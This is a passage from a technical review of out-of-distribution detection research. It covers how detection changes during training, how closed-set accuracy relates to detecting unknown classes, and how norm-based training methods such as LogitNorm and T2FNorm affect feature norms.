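*Unleashing Mask* attributes the decline to atypical training images. Networks tend to learn typical images first. At epoch 60, the DenseNet still misclassified some training images, which lay close to the boundaries between classes and often looked unusual. The network learned these in the remaining epochs and became more confident about both familiar and unfamiliar images. The energy scores of the two groups overlapped more at epoch 100 than at epoch 60.

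This explanation fits the idea that a network treats unfamiliar images like hard training examples. Once the network has learned those examples and lengthened their feature vectors, unfamiliar images that resemble them may get longer vectors too. The resemblance would help detection early in training and harm it later.

To test the explanation, the researchers returned to the network from epoch 60 and ranked the training images by loss. They trained one copy further on a few hundred typical images and another on the same number of atypical ones. At the start of this further training, the first copy classified all its images correctly, while the second classified between 1% and 17% of its images correctly. They compared such pairs across two architectures, two datasets and three image-set sizes.

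In all 12 comparisons, the copy that trained on atypical images had the higher FPR95, by 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points. With 200 CIFAR-10 images, for example, the DenseNet's FPR95 was 62.1% after atypical images and 60.0% after typical ones. For the wide ResNet, the figures were 66.4% and 59.9%.

These results support the explanation only weakly. The copies trained on typical images also detected poorly. The DenseNet copy had an FPR95 of 60.0%, compared with 42.7% for an ordinary, fully trained network in the main experiments, so training further on any small set of images may harm detection. The atypical images may also have done more harm simply because they changed the weights more, since the typical images had a low loss from the start.

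*Unleashing Mask* also includes a theorem that treats ordinary training as if the network had also learned from a set of imaginary unfamiliar images. It bounds the detection error by how far these are from real unfamiliar images. The theorem doesn't settle whether atypical images affect this distance, because it assumes they do.

### What it costs to return to an earlier stage

If the explanation is right, making a finished network forget its atypical images should restore detection. The method first switches off a small share of the weights at random, which makes the network misclassify mainly atypical images, and records the resulting training loss. It then trains the complete network further with this loss as a target. Whenever the loss falls below the target, the training step raises it, so the network cannot fit every image again.

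The table compares the energy score before and after this procedure.

| Training data | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 0.921 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 93.9% | 92.7% | 58.5% | 40.4% | 0.877 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 74.9% | 64.6% | 78.5% | 74.1% | 0.763 | 0.762 |
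| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 75.0% | 59.1% | 81.4% | 74.3% | 0.740 | 0.761 |

On CIFAR-10, the procedure lowered accuracy by just over one point and improved detection considerably. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points, and the DenseNet's AUROC did not improve. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, so the network may need the atypical images to learn what each class looks like.

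The benefit also depends on the kind of unfamiliar image. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on scene photographs from the LSUN collection fell from 35.1% to 22.5%. On CIFAR-10 images, which resemble the training data much more closely, FPR95 rose from 82.2% to 89.6%, and AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.661. The network probably lost details it needed to tell similar classes apart.

A second version of the method leaves the weights unchanged and learns which of them to switch off for detection. The complete network still classifies the images, so accuracy stays the same, but each image has to go through the network twice. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, this version lowered FPR95 to 30.7%.

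Both versions need a suitable target for the loss, which the researchers chose using TinyImageNet images as stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs. Anyone who wants to stop training at the best stage for detection needs similar stand-ins, because that stage can't be identified from the familiar images alone.

### Text classifiers and object detectors

The decline also occurs in language models, not just small image classifiers. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues studied BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three language models already trained on large amounts of text, in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022). They trained each one further to classify film reviews by sentiment, newsgroup posts by topic or questions by type. They saved the models after 1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 steps, and repeated the training with three random seeds. The unfamiliar texts came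 from the other classification tasks and from four more collections.

They tested MSP, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and their own new detector, which averages the features from all layers. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data, accounting for the shape of the training distribution. Longer training made detection worse for every combination of model and score except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. The false-positive rate at a fixed threshold worsened more than AUROC.

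The models had converged after 3,000 steps, and their validation loss had not risen by 20,000. Colombo and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. Their finding covers far more settings than the CIFAR experiments, but their models were pretrained on general text. Longer training on a narrow task may erase some of the features learned in pretraining, which cannot happen in a classifier that starts from random weights.

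*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) reports a similar decline in a network that locates objects in street photographs, though this network, unlike an ordinary classifier, was trained partly on artificial unfamiliar objects. Over four epochs, its average precision, which rewards finding the right objects without false alarms, rose from about 34% to 41% on known objects. On unfamiliar objects, it fell from 26.3% to 23.7% in one test collection and from 31.7% to 26.0% in another, and barely changed in a third. Stopping after one epoch would have kept the better detection of unfamiliar objects, but average precision on known objects would have been about seven points lower.

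### Comparing models and comparing stages

These declines and the gains from long recipes can both hold. *Unleashing Mask* points out that it compares stages of one model, while Vaze and colleagues compare different models. More accurate models can be better detectors than less accurate ones at the end of training, even if each model was a better detector earlier on.

They illustrate this with two CIFAR-10 networks. The DenseNet is more accurate than the wide ResNet and also detects better, both before and after the forgetting procedure. However, the accuracies differ by only 0.15 points and the FPR95 values by almost 16, so architecture is a more likely cause of the detection gap than accuracy. The distinction between models and training stages is sound, but two networks are too few to show that accuracy and detection are correlated across models. Krumpl and colleagues also compared finished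 models when they found a decline under advanced training recipes, so that decline is a separate effect from a peak within one run.

The TinyImageNet results for 200 and 600 epochs are nearly a comparison of one network at two stages of training. The 600-epoch run restarts its learning rate at epochs 200 and 400, so its first 200 epochs follow the same learning-rate curve as the 200-epoch run. Both measurements come at the end of a cycle, when the learning rate is almost zero. They show that the network was better at the end of the third cycle than at the end of the first, but not whether it was better still in the middle of a cycle.

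In *Unleashing Mask*, the stage with good detection came while the learning rate was still high. On a cosine curve that starts at 0.1, the rate at epoch 60 of 100 is about 0.035. Small learning rates let a network fit details of the training set, including its odd images, so the later decline in detection may come from the low rates at the end of each cycle rather than from long training itself. RandAugment also changes each image every time it appears in training, which makes individual images harder to memorize and may delay the decline.

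The studies also test different kinds of unfamiliar input. The unknown classes of TinyImageNet come from the same collection as the known ones, and a network needs detailed features to tell them apart. *Unleashing Mask* mostly tests on other image collections, such as textures and scenes, and its forgetting procedure stopped helping when the unfamiliar images resembled the training data. Longer training may therefore keep improving detection of similar new classes after it has begun to harm detection of very different images.

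AUROC does not always peak early in training. In the two-feature network of Vaze and colleagues, it was higher at epoch 200 than at epoch 15 or 50, although with only these three measurements, it could have peaked between epochs 50 and 200.

### A worse score does not imply a smaller norm gap

None of the studies that found a decline in detection measured feature norms in the runs where it happened. *Unleashing Mask* tracks the energy score and other logit-based scores, and Colombo and colleagues compare detectors by AUROC and error rates. Vaze and colleagues recorded norms in their 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, but not for the TinyImageNet recipes. These experiments therefore don't show whether the norm gap shrinks when detection gets worse.

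The norm gap could easily keep growing while the difference between the largest logits shrinks. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1. In the middle of training, a familiar image has a feature norm of 20 and a cosine of 0.9 with its class's weight vector, while an unfamiliar image has a norm of 12 and a largest cosine of 0.4. Their largest logits are 18 and 4.8, a difference of 13.2. By the end, the norms have grown to 25 and 15. The familiar image's cosine is still 0.9, but the unfamiliar image's features have turned towards one of the classes, with a cosine of 0.7. The norm gap has widened from 8 to 10, but the largest logits are now 22.5 and 10.5, a difference of 12.

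Detection can also get worse while the gap in the score itself grows, if the unfamiliar scores rise and spread out. More unfamiliar inputs would then score as high as familiar ones, as in the earlier example with a larger gap and more spread.

*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports a case in which a growing gap did not mean better detection. It used image generators that can estimate how likely an image is under their training data. When one was trained on small ImageNet pictures, the gap between its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images kept growing during training, but its AUROC was no higher than that of a partly trained model.

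### Averaging the weights from different stages

Averaging the weights from several points in training might preserve some of the detection ability a network loses later. The street-scene detector in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* keeps a running average of its weights, combining 99.5% of the old average with 0.5% of the current weights at each step. After every epoch, the averaged weights gave higher average precision on unfamiliar objects than the current weights in all three collections. After the first epoch, for example, they scored 36.1% in one collection, compared with 31.7% for the current weights.

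The running average of the weights did not stop the decline. In the same collection, its precision fell to 27.5% by the fourth epoch, only 1.5 points above the ordinary network. After 200 steps, a set of weights counts for only about 37% as much as the newest one, so the average smooths out recent fluctuations but cannot recover the network from a much earlier stage of training.

Shinohara and Aizawa (2026), in *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested averages over much longer stretches of training. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs and saved its weights after each epoch. They then used trainable weight averaging to combine saved weights into one network, with another 50 epochs of training on the familiar classes to determine how much each set should count. For comparison, they trained the ordinary network for 50 more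 epochs.

Plain averaging lowered the AUROC of the energy score on all three collections of unfamiliar images (from 0.769 to 0.712 on textures, for example) and lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 72.6%. With two other architectures, it lowered the energy AUROC in four of six tests.

Averaging weights from the first 101 epochs gave an energy AUROC of 0.835, while averaging those from epochs 101 to 200 gave 0.789. The learning rate dropped tenfold at epoch 100, so the better average came almost entirely from before the drop. This fits the idea that the late, low-rate part of training harms detection. But averaging only the first 51 epochs gave just 0.794, and every averaged model was trained for another 50 epochs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stopping early.

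Shinohara and Aizawa also let the method reduce the strongest component of the classifier's weight matrix. This raised accuracy to 75.0% and, on house numbers, raised the energy AUROC to 0.884, compared with 0.835 for plain averaging and 0.848 for ordinary further training. On the same images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score, which is computed directly from the features, fell from 0.841 with plain averaging to 0.663 with the modified version.

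## Closed-set accuracy and the detection of unknown classes

The training recipes that improved detection on TinyImageNet also made the network more accurate on its known classes. Vaze and colleagues argue that, in general, the better a classifier tells its known classes apart, the better it detects unknown ones. Higher accuracy could also plausibly hurt detection, because a network that fits its training classes very closely might lose the features that reveal something new. If Vaze and colleagues are right, adopting the best methods from ordinary image classification is enough to improve detection.

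### Small benchmarks and ImageNet

Vaze and colleagues first trained their small VGG32 network in three ways. The baseline used ordinary cross-entropy training and scored images by MSP. ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, which represents everything outside that class, and scores an image by its greatest distance from any of these points. ARPL + CS also trains on generated images that imitate unknown classes.

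They ran each method on five tests, each with five choices of known classes. Two were the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet tests described earlier. In two more, on handwritten digits and house numbers, the network also trained on six of the ten classes. In the fifth, CIFAR+50, it trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown images came from 50 CIFAR-100 classes. Across all runs, the Pearson correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

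Some of this correlation comes from differences between the datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to reject, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so the points would line up to some extent even if making a network more accurate on one dataset did nothing for detection. The results within TinyImageNet also suggest a weaker link. Across the five choices of known classes, the baseline's standard deviation was 4.8 points for accuracy but only 0.014 for AUROC. However, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93 across the TinyImageNet recipes, where the dataset stayed the same.

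Vaze and colleagues also note that the trend is less clear at very high accuracy. They suggest this may be because AUROC is also close to its maximum there, which leaves little room for a pattern to show, or because the relationship itself weakens as accuracy levels off.

They then tested networks already trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes, from the VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet, vision transformer and MLP-Mixer families. The unknown classes came from a larger version of ImageNet with about 11,000 categories, which form a tree running from general to specific. For each unused category, they added up its distances in the tree to all the known classes. They put 1,000 distant categories in an "easy" set and 1,000 close ones in a "hard" set.

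| Networks compared | Correlation, hard unknown classes | Correlation, easy unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNets only | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The stronger correlation for hard classes makes sense, since rejecting a class that resembles a known one takes the same fine detail as telling two known classes apart. Vaze and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation across model families to large differences in architecture. The vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining images included the unknown classes, which gave it an advantage.

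The near-perfect correlation among ResNets could reflect network size as much as accuracy, because ResNets differ mainly in depth and larger networks are usually more accurate.

On datasets limited to one subject, such as birds or cars, closed-set accuracy doesn't determine how well a model detects unknown classes. Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 bird species and tested it on other species. With cross-entropy training and MLS, it had 86.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.883 on easy unknown species and 0.793 on hard ones. With an improved version of ARPL, accuracy was almost the same at 85.9%, but the AUROCs fell to 0.835 and 0.755. When the classes were car models, accuracy with MLS was 97.1%, 11 points higher than on birds, but the AUROC on hard unknown classes was only 0.822.

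### What the maximum logit adds

Vaze and colleagues used the correlation to build a stronger baseline. They trained VGG32 for 600 epochs with better augmentation and learning-rate schedules, and tried both MSP and MLS as scores. The table compares their AUROCs with the MSP figures quoted in earlier papers and with the AUROCs from improved ARPL + CS training. CIFAR+10 works like CIFAR+50 but has ten unknown classes.

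| Test | MSP, earlier figures | MSP, better training | MLS, better training | ARPL + CS, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| House numbers | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR+10 | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.825 |

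On average, better training raised the AUROC of MSP by 0.139, and switching to MLS added 0.017. Part of the gain from training only corrects for the very short training behind the earlier figures. MLS helped most on the three CIFAR tests, by 0.023 to 0.035, and hardly at all on TinyImageNet. On average, MLS almost matches the AUROC of the much more elaborate ARPL + CS. Earlier papers often did not report closed-set accuracy, so part of the progress they credited to new detection methods may have come from better classifiers.

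### Two explanations for the correlation

Vaze and colleagues offer one explanation based on calibration and another based on feature norms.

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that with unlimited data the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A network at that minimum is therefore perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that networks with lower test error are closer to the minimum and so better calibrated. If low confidence is a sign of an unknown class, more accurate networks should then be better at detecting unknown classes.

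Only the statement about the minimum is a mathematical result, and it concerns images from the known classes. A network that gives every known image a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. If it also gives every unknown image a confidence of 0.9, the AUROC of MSP is 0.5, but the network is still perfectly calibrated because calibration is defined only on known images. Calibration therefore guarantees nothing about unknown classes. The example also shows that a calibrated network need not separate its correct predictions from its mistakes.

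The feature-norm explanation comes from an experiment that tracked norms. According to this explanation, stronger cross-entropy classifiers push features further from the origin but keep the features of uncertain images close to it, which should make unknown classes easier to detect.

The experiment doesn't compare networks of different accuracy, so it can't show that a more accurate network has a larger norm gap. A larger gap also wouldn't by itself mean better detection.

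### Larger collections of classifiers

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested the claim on 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. Its unknown classes came from the larger ImageNet collection, excluding any that overlapped with a known class, such as "bear" when "brown bear" was known.

Galil and colleagues then built a separate set of tests for each classifier. They measured the average MSP that the classifier gave to 150 images of each unknown class and sorted the classes from lowest to highest average. From this list they formed 11 groups of 1,000 classes, from the easiest for that classifier to the hardest, and tested the classifier on 50 other images per class. This avoids favoring classifiers that happen to handle one fixed set of hard images well, but two classifiers may face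 different unknown classes at the same level of difficulty.

Accuracy was the property most closely related to detection. Its Spearman correlation with average AUROC, which compares how the classifiers rank on the two measures, was 0.65. The correlation was between 0.6 and 0.73 at each of the nine easiest levels, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate 20% of classifiers. Some drop is expected in such a narrow range of accuracy, because other differences between the networks can easily hide small differences in accuracy, so the lower figures don't prove that the relationship itself changes.

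Among the most accurate classifiers, detection correlated more strongly with how well a network's confidence reflects its own mistakes than with its accuracy. This was measured as the probability that a correctly classified known image gets a higher MSP than a misclassified one. The measure's correlation with detection was 0.4 to 0.5 over all the classifiers and 0.54 to 0.77 among the most accurate 20%.

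Even the best classifiers failed on some unknown classes. Each of the 525 networks labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly photographs as monarchs, a known class that looks almost the same.

The advantage of MLS also did not hold across the whole collection. Most classifiers detected unknown classes worse with MLS than with MSP. Some vision transformers did much better with MLS, and the best of them, ViT-L/32-384, gained 10.6%.

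Wang and colleagues found that more accurate networks detected unfamiliar inputs better on small datasets, but that accuracy and detection were negatively correlated on large ones. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit score (MLS) had an average AUROC of 0.944 on six other image collections, compared with 0.934 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On four open-set tests, MLS averaged 0.903 and MSP 0.889.

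Krumpl and colleagues attribute the negative result to the choice of networks, which they describe as a narrow set examined in the context of outlier exposure, a method that also trains the network on unfamiliar images. A comparison with few low-accuracy networks would miss the range where detection improves with accuracy.

### One architecture and 56 ways to train it

To separate the effect of training from that of size and architecture, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. The training methods included:

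- the original recipe
- various kinds of data augmentation
- adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network
- self-supervised or contrastive training followed by training the classifier with labels
- modern recipes that combine many improvements

They tested 21 detectors on each network, tuning those with adjustable settings to that network. The unfamiliar images came from eight collections in four categories. The "near" category contains classes similar to those of ImageNet, and "far" includes textures and wildlife photographs. "Extreme" consists of handwritten digits and clothing pictures, and "synthetic" consists of artificial test images.

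Among networks with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.19%, detection tended to improve with accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and AUROC. Above that, the correlation was −0.08, which is so weak that it mainly shows that extra accuracy stopped helping. The correlation over all the networks was 0.04, which hides both trends. Some recipes did far worse than the slight average decline above 76.19% suggests.

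The table shows seven of the networks. The AUROC and FPR95 are averages over all 21 detectors and eight collections.

| Training | Accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with altered textures | 60.22% | 0.847 | 47.2% |
| Adversarial training | 63.94% | 0.803 | 65.5% |
| Ordinary training | 75.90% | 0.889 | 42.3% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 0.897 | 40.8% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 0.841 | 52.9% |
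| CutMix | 78.62% | 0.797 | 58.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 0.743 | 62.9% |

AugMix combines several distorted versions of one image. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. TorchVision 2, the newer training recipe from a widely used software library, combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a running average of the weights.

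AugMix and MixUp produced almost equal accuracy, but their average AUROCs differ by 0.056. The difference is larger between the A1 and A1h recipes from another library, timm, which reached 80.14% and 80.15% accuracy with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.757. At the low end of accuracy, the network trained on altered textures was less accurate than the adversarially trained one but detected unfamiliar images better. Adversarially trained networks make up most of the low-accuracy group, so the early rise may partly be due to that method.

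The same networks are evidence against the calibration argument. Krumpl and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) of 3.6 points for the original recipe and 41.3 points for the more accurate TorchVision 2. Most of the second figure must come from underconfidence, because a network that is right 81% of the time can be overconfident by at most 19 points on average. Accuracy and calibration therefore don't always improve together. Calibration also predicted detection poorly. Across all the networks, calibration error had a correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, driven mostly by the adversarially trained networks.

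Averaging over 21 detectors hides differences between them. The early rise was steep for MSP and modest for detectors that measure distances in feature space. The later fall was large for ReAct, which caps unusually high feature activations, and for SCALE, which rescales the activations. It was negligible for GRAM, which compares patterns of activation in several layers with those seen in training. ReAct and SCALE worked best or nearly best on networks trained with the original recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test detectors. The average decline therefore partly reflects how closely some detectors fit that recipe.

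Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. They were more accurate than the ResNets but not better at detection.

### Misclassified images and the correlation

Higher accuracy can raise AUROC even if the network handles unfamiliar images no better. A network often has low confidence on the familiar images it misclassifies, so a score such as MSP easily confuses them with unfamiliar images. A more accurate network misclassifies fewer familiar images, which leaves fewer to confuse with unfamiliar ones.

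Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, studied this problem by training classifiers on partly wrong labels. They trained three architectures on 22 versions of the labels, four clean and the rest 9% to 40% wrong. With three random seeds and two saved stages per run, this gave 396 classifiers. They tested 20 detectors on each classifier, using seven collections of unfamiliar images and familiar test images whose labels were always correct.

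Even a small share of wrong labels weakened detection. KNN, a detector that measures the distance to nearby training features, had an AUROC for CIFAR-10 of 0.936 with clean labels. This fell to 0.901 when human annotators had mislabeled 9% of the images and 0.863 when they had mislabeled 40%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also calculated AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified familiar images. Most detectors were poor at telling the incorrectly classified ones from unfamiliar images. They propose this as a simple explanation of why MSP correlates so strongly with accuracy.

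Krumpl and colleagues made the same comparison with their 56 networks:

| Detector | Correctly classified vs unfamiliar | Misclassified vs unfamiliar | Correctly classified vs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 | 0.848 |
| KNN | 0.891 | 0.840 | 0.632 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.500 |

The last column shows how well each score identifies images the network misclassified. MSP does this well, and GRAM does not do it at all. MSP is also the worst of the detectors at separating misclassified images from unfamiliar ones.

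The effect of accuracy on the overall AUROC follows directly. A randomly chosen familiar image is correctly classified with probability a, the network's accuracy, so

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(misclassified)

For MSP, this gives 0.7 × 0.907 + 0.3 × 0.677 = 0.838 at 70% accuracy and 0.8 × 0.907 + 0.2 × 0.677 = 0.861 at 80% accuracy. The AUROC rises by 0.023 although the network is no better at separating either group from unfamiliar images. The same change in accuracy raises the AUROC for KNN only from 0.876 to 0.881 and makes no difference for GRAM.

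This effect is probably too small to explain the whole correlation that Vaze and colleagues found. Between their weakest and strongest TinyImageNet recipes, accuracy rose by 21 points and AUROC by 0.144. If the two groups differed as much as they do for MSP in the table, the change in the mixture would account for about 0.048 of the AUROC gain, or a third. This estimate is rough because they used MLS and a much smaller network.

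The mixture also cannot explain why detection declines at high accuracy. As long as correctly classified images are easier to separate from unfamiliar ones than misclassified images are, fewer mistakes alone can only raise the overall AUROC. It can fall only if detection gets worse within at least one of the two groups. Krumpl and colleagues found the same rise and fall in both groups, and the two groups' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.87. In the networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, the mixture had almost no effect because misclassified images were about as easy to separate from unfamiliar ones as correctly classified images were.

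The two studies differ on the source of the correlation. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with detection, almost entirely because more accurate networks better separated correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones. Among the 56 ResNets, the correlation was weak for both correctly and incorrectly classified images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues varied the dataset, architecture and label quality together, so the correlation they found may reflect any of these.

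AUROC counts the rejection of a misclassified known image as an error, but a user may be glad to have the wrong answer withheld. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) counts a known image as a success only if the detector accepts it and the network classifies it correctly. For the weakest TinyImageNet recipe of Vaze and colleagues, MLS had a slightly better AUROC than MSP, but MSP had the better OSCR, at 0.514 compared with 0.507.

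### Which detector suits which network

Krumpl and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in AUROC came from the network, the detector, the category of unfamiliar images, and combinations of these.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Category of unfamiliar images | 34.2% |
| Combination of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Combination of detector and category | 5.3% |
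| Combination of network and category | 3.4% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Unexplained | 10.6% |

The combination of network and detector matters more than the separate effects of the two added together. A detector that does well with one training recipe may do badly with another, so results from a single network are weak evidence of how good the detector is in general. Leaving out the "near" category, on which nearly all detectors perform poorly, raised the combination's share to about a third.

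Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the layout of a network's features helps explain which detectors work on it. In networks trained on four smaller datasets, they measured how closely the features matched neural collapse. Detectors tended to rank in a similar order on networks with similar measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. This link remained after they controlled for accuracy on the known classes.

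They also used the measurements to choose detectors for new networks without any unfamiliar images. After learning from one architecture, VGG-13, the method produced a short list of detectors for ResNet-18 networks. Choosing the best detector from the list reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the best single detector. This reduction depends on the user knowing which detector on the list is best, which would take unfamiliar test images.

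### Shorter features and overlapping logits

To find out why some accurate networks detect unknown classes poorly, Krumpl and colleagues compared the features of four ResNet-50s trained with the original recipe, MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2. On ImageNet test images, they measured the mean and standard deviation of the feature norms, the total variance of the features, the number of dimensions the features effectively use, and the share of activations close to zero.

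Accuracy rose from the original training recipe to MixUp, then CutMix, then TorchVision 2, but the features became more compressed at each step. MixUp lowered the variance, the norms and the effective number of dimensions. CutMix reduced the variance and norms further and left more activations near zero. TorchVision 2 gave far smaller norms and variance than CutMix, and its share of activations near zero was more than a hundred times that of the original recipe.

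The maximum logits also fell into a narrower range and overlapped more with those of unfamiliar images. The table shows MLS results with iNaturalist wildlife photographs as the unfamiliar images.

| Training | Accuracy | FPR95 of MLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.19% | 30.6% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.7% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.9% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.5% |

At the usual threshold, the detector accepted about three in ten wildlife photographs with the original recipe and nearly eight in ten with the most accurate network. ReAct did even worse, as its FPR95 rose from 16.8% to 88.6%. It relies on unfamiliar images having unusually high activations in some features, a pattern that gradually changed across the four networks. Detectors based on distances or on patterns in several layers deteriorated less.

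These results conflict with the idea that more accurate classifiers produce longer feature vectors, since the most accurate of the four networks had the shortest ones. However, Vaze and colleagues made that argument for plain cross-entropy with a single correct class per image, while MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing all change the training targets.

Shorter vectors alone would not harm detection, so the direct evidence that separability got worse is the overlap between the maximum logits of familiar and unfamiliar images. Krumpl and colleagues measured norms only for familiar images, so their comparison doesn't show whether the vectors of unfamiliar images shrank by a smaller factor or turned towards the known classes.

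## Training recipes and models that widen, shrink or reverse the gap

Longer feature vectors lower the cross-entropy loss on images the network already classifies correctly, so the norms and the norm gap usually grow together. If this effect causes the gap, the gap should disappear when the training is changed so that longer vectors no longer lower the loss.

### Removing length from the loss

Three methods use L2 normalization, which divides a vector by its own length. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, normalize the feature vector before it reaches the classifier. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, do the same and then multiply the vector by a constant, 1/τ. LogitNorm, by Wei and colleagues, normalizes the logits instead and also multiplies them by 1/τ.

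| Method | Normalized vector | Length during training | What the detector reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | Features | 1 | Feature norm before normalization |
| LogitNorm | Logits | 25 (τ = 0.04, CIFAR-10) | Scores from the unnormalized logits |
| T2FNorm | Features | 10 (τ = 0.1) | Scores from the unnormalized features |

All three methods score images with the vector before normalization, because its length can vary from image to image. When Regmi and colleagues left normalization on during scoring, the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network rose from 19.7% to 48.7%.

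With LogitNorm, doubling all the logits of an image does not change its training loss, so the loss can fall only if the logit vector turns towards the correct class. With ten classes and a normalized logit vector of length 1, the correct class's logit can exceed the others by at most √(10/9), about 1.05, which keeps the loss above 1.42. Wei and colleagues give a looser lower bound of 0.80 and point out that a high minimum makes training difficult. With a temperature τ of 0.04, the largest possible margin is 26.4, and direction alone can bring the loss almost to zero.

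Normalizing the features is a weaker restriction, because the classifier's weight vectors can still grow and raise the logits, though this doesn't lengthen any feature vector.

### What happened to the norms

Regmi and colleagues compared the methods on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with five runs each. The table shows the mean feature norms and the detection results for MSP, averaged over nine other image datasets.

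| Training | Familiar norm | Unfamiliar norm | Norm gap | Ratio | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.907 | 53.4% |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 2.8 | 0.960 | 22.1% |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 0.965 | 19.7% |

The gap remained when training no longer rewarded larger norms. With T2FNorm it was almost as large as with cross-entropy, but the detector accepted far fewer unfamiliar images. The ratio of the mean norms for familiar and unfamiliar images reflects this improvement much better than their difference, because all the norms had shrunk. Accuracy hardly changed, at 94.8% for cross-entropy, 94.1% for LogitNorm and 94.9% for T2FNorm.

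Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in the logits of a wide ResNet after 200 epochs. With cross-entropy, the logit vectors had a mean length of 12.8 for CIFAR-10 images and 10.9 for house numbers. With LogitNorm, the means were 1.48 and 0.49. LogitNorm roughly halved the difference, from 1.9 to 1.0, yet the average FPR95 of MSP on six datasets fell from 49.5% to 15.7%.

Small norms alone don't explain this. Wei and colleagues also trained a network with the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the norm of the logit vector. The penalty shrank the norms of both groups almost equally, to 1.90 and 1.74, and FPR95 rose to 57.6%.

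LogitNorm also helps with unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. Xu and Yang (2026), in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 reject images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. FPR95 was 48.2% for MSP after ordinary training and 29.3% with LogitNorm.

But LogitNorm doesn't suit every detector. DICE, for example, computes the logits from only the most important classifier weights. Regmi and colleagues found that its FPR95 on a DenseNet was 30.3% after ordinary training, 73.9% after LogitNorm and 20.0% after T2FNorm. They also found that LogitNorm makes the classifier's weights small and even, which may leave DICE with no clearly important weights to select.

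### Normalized features and training length

Haas and colleagues used the feature norm itself as the score, so their results are the most direct evidence about the gap. The table gives the norm's AUROC for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 15 networks per setting.

| Training | Epochs | Accuracy | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 60 | 89.8% | 0.656 | 0.771 | 0.804 |
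| Cross-entropy | 350 | 93.7% | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
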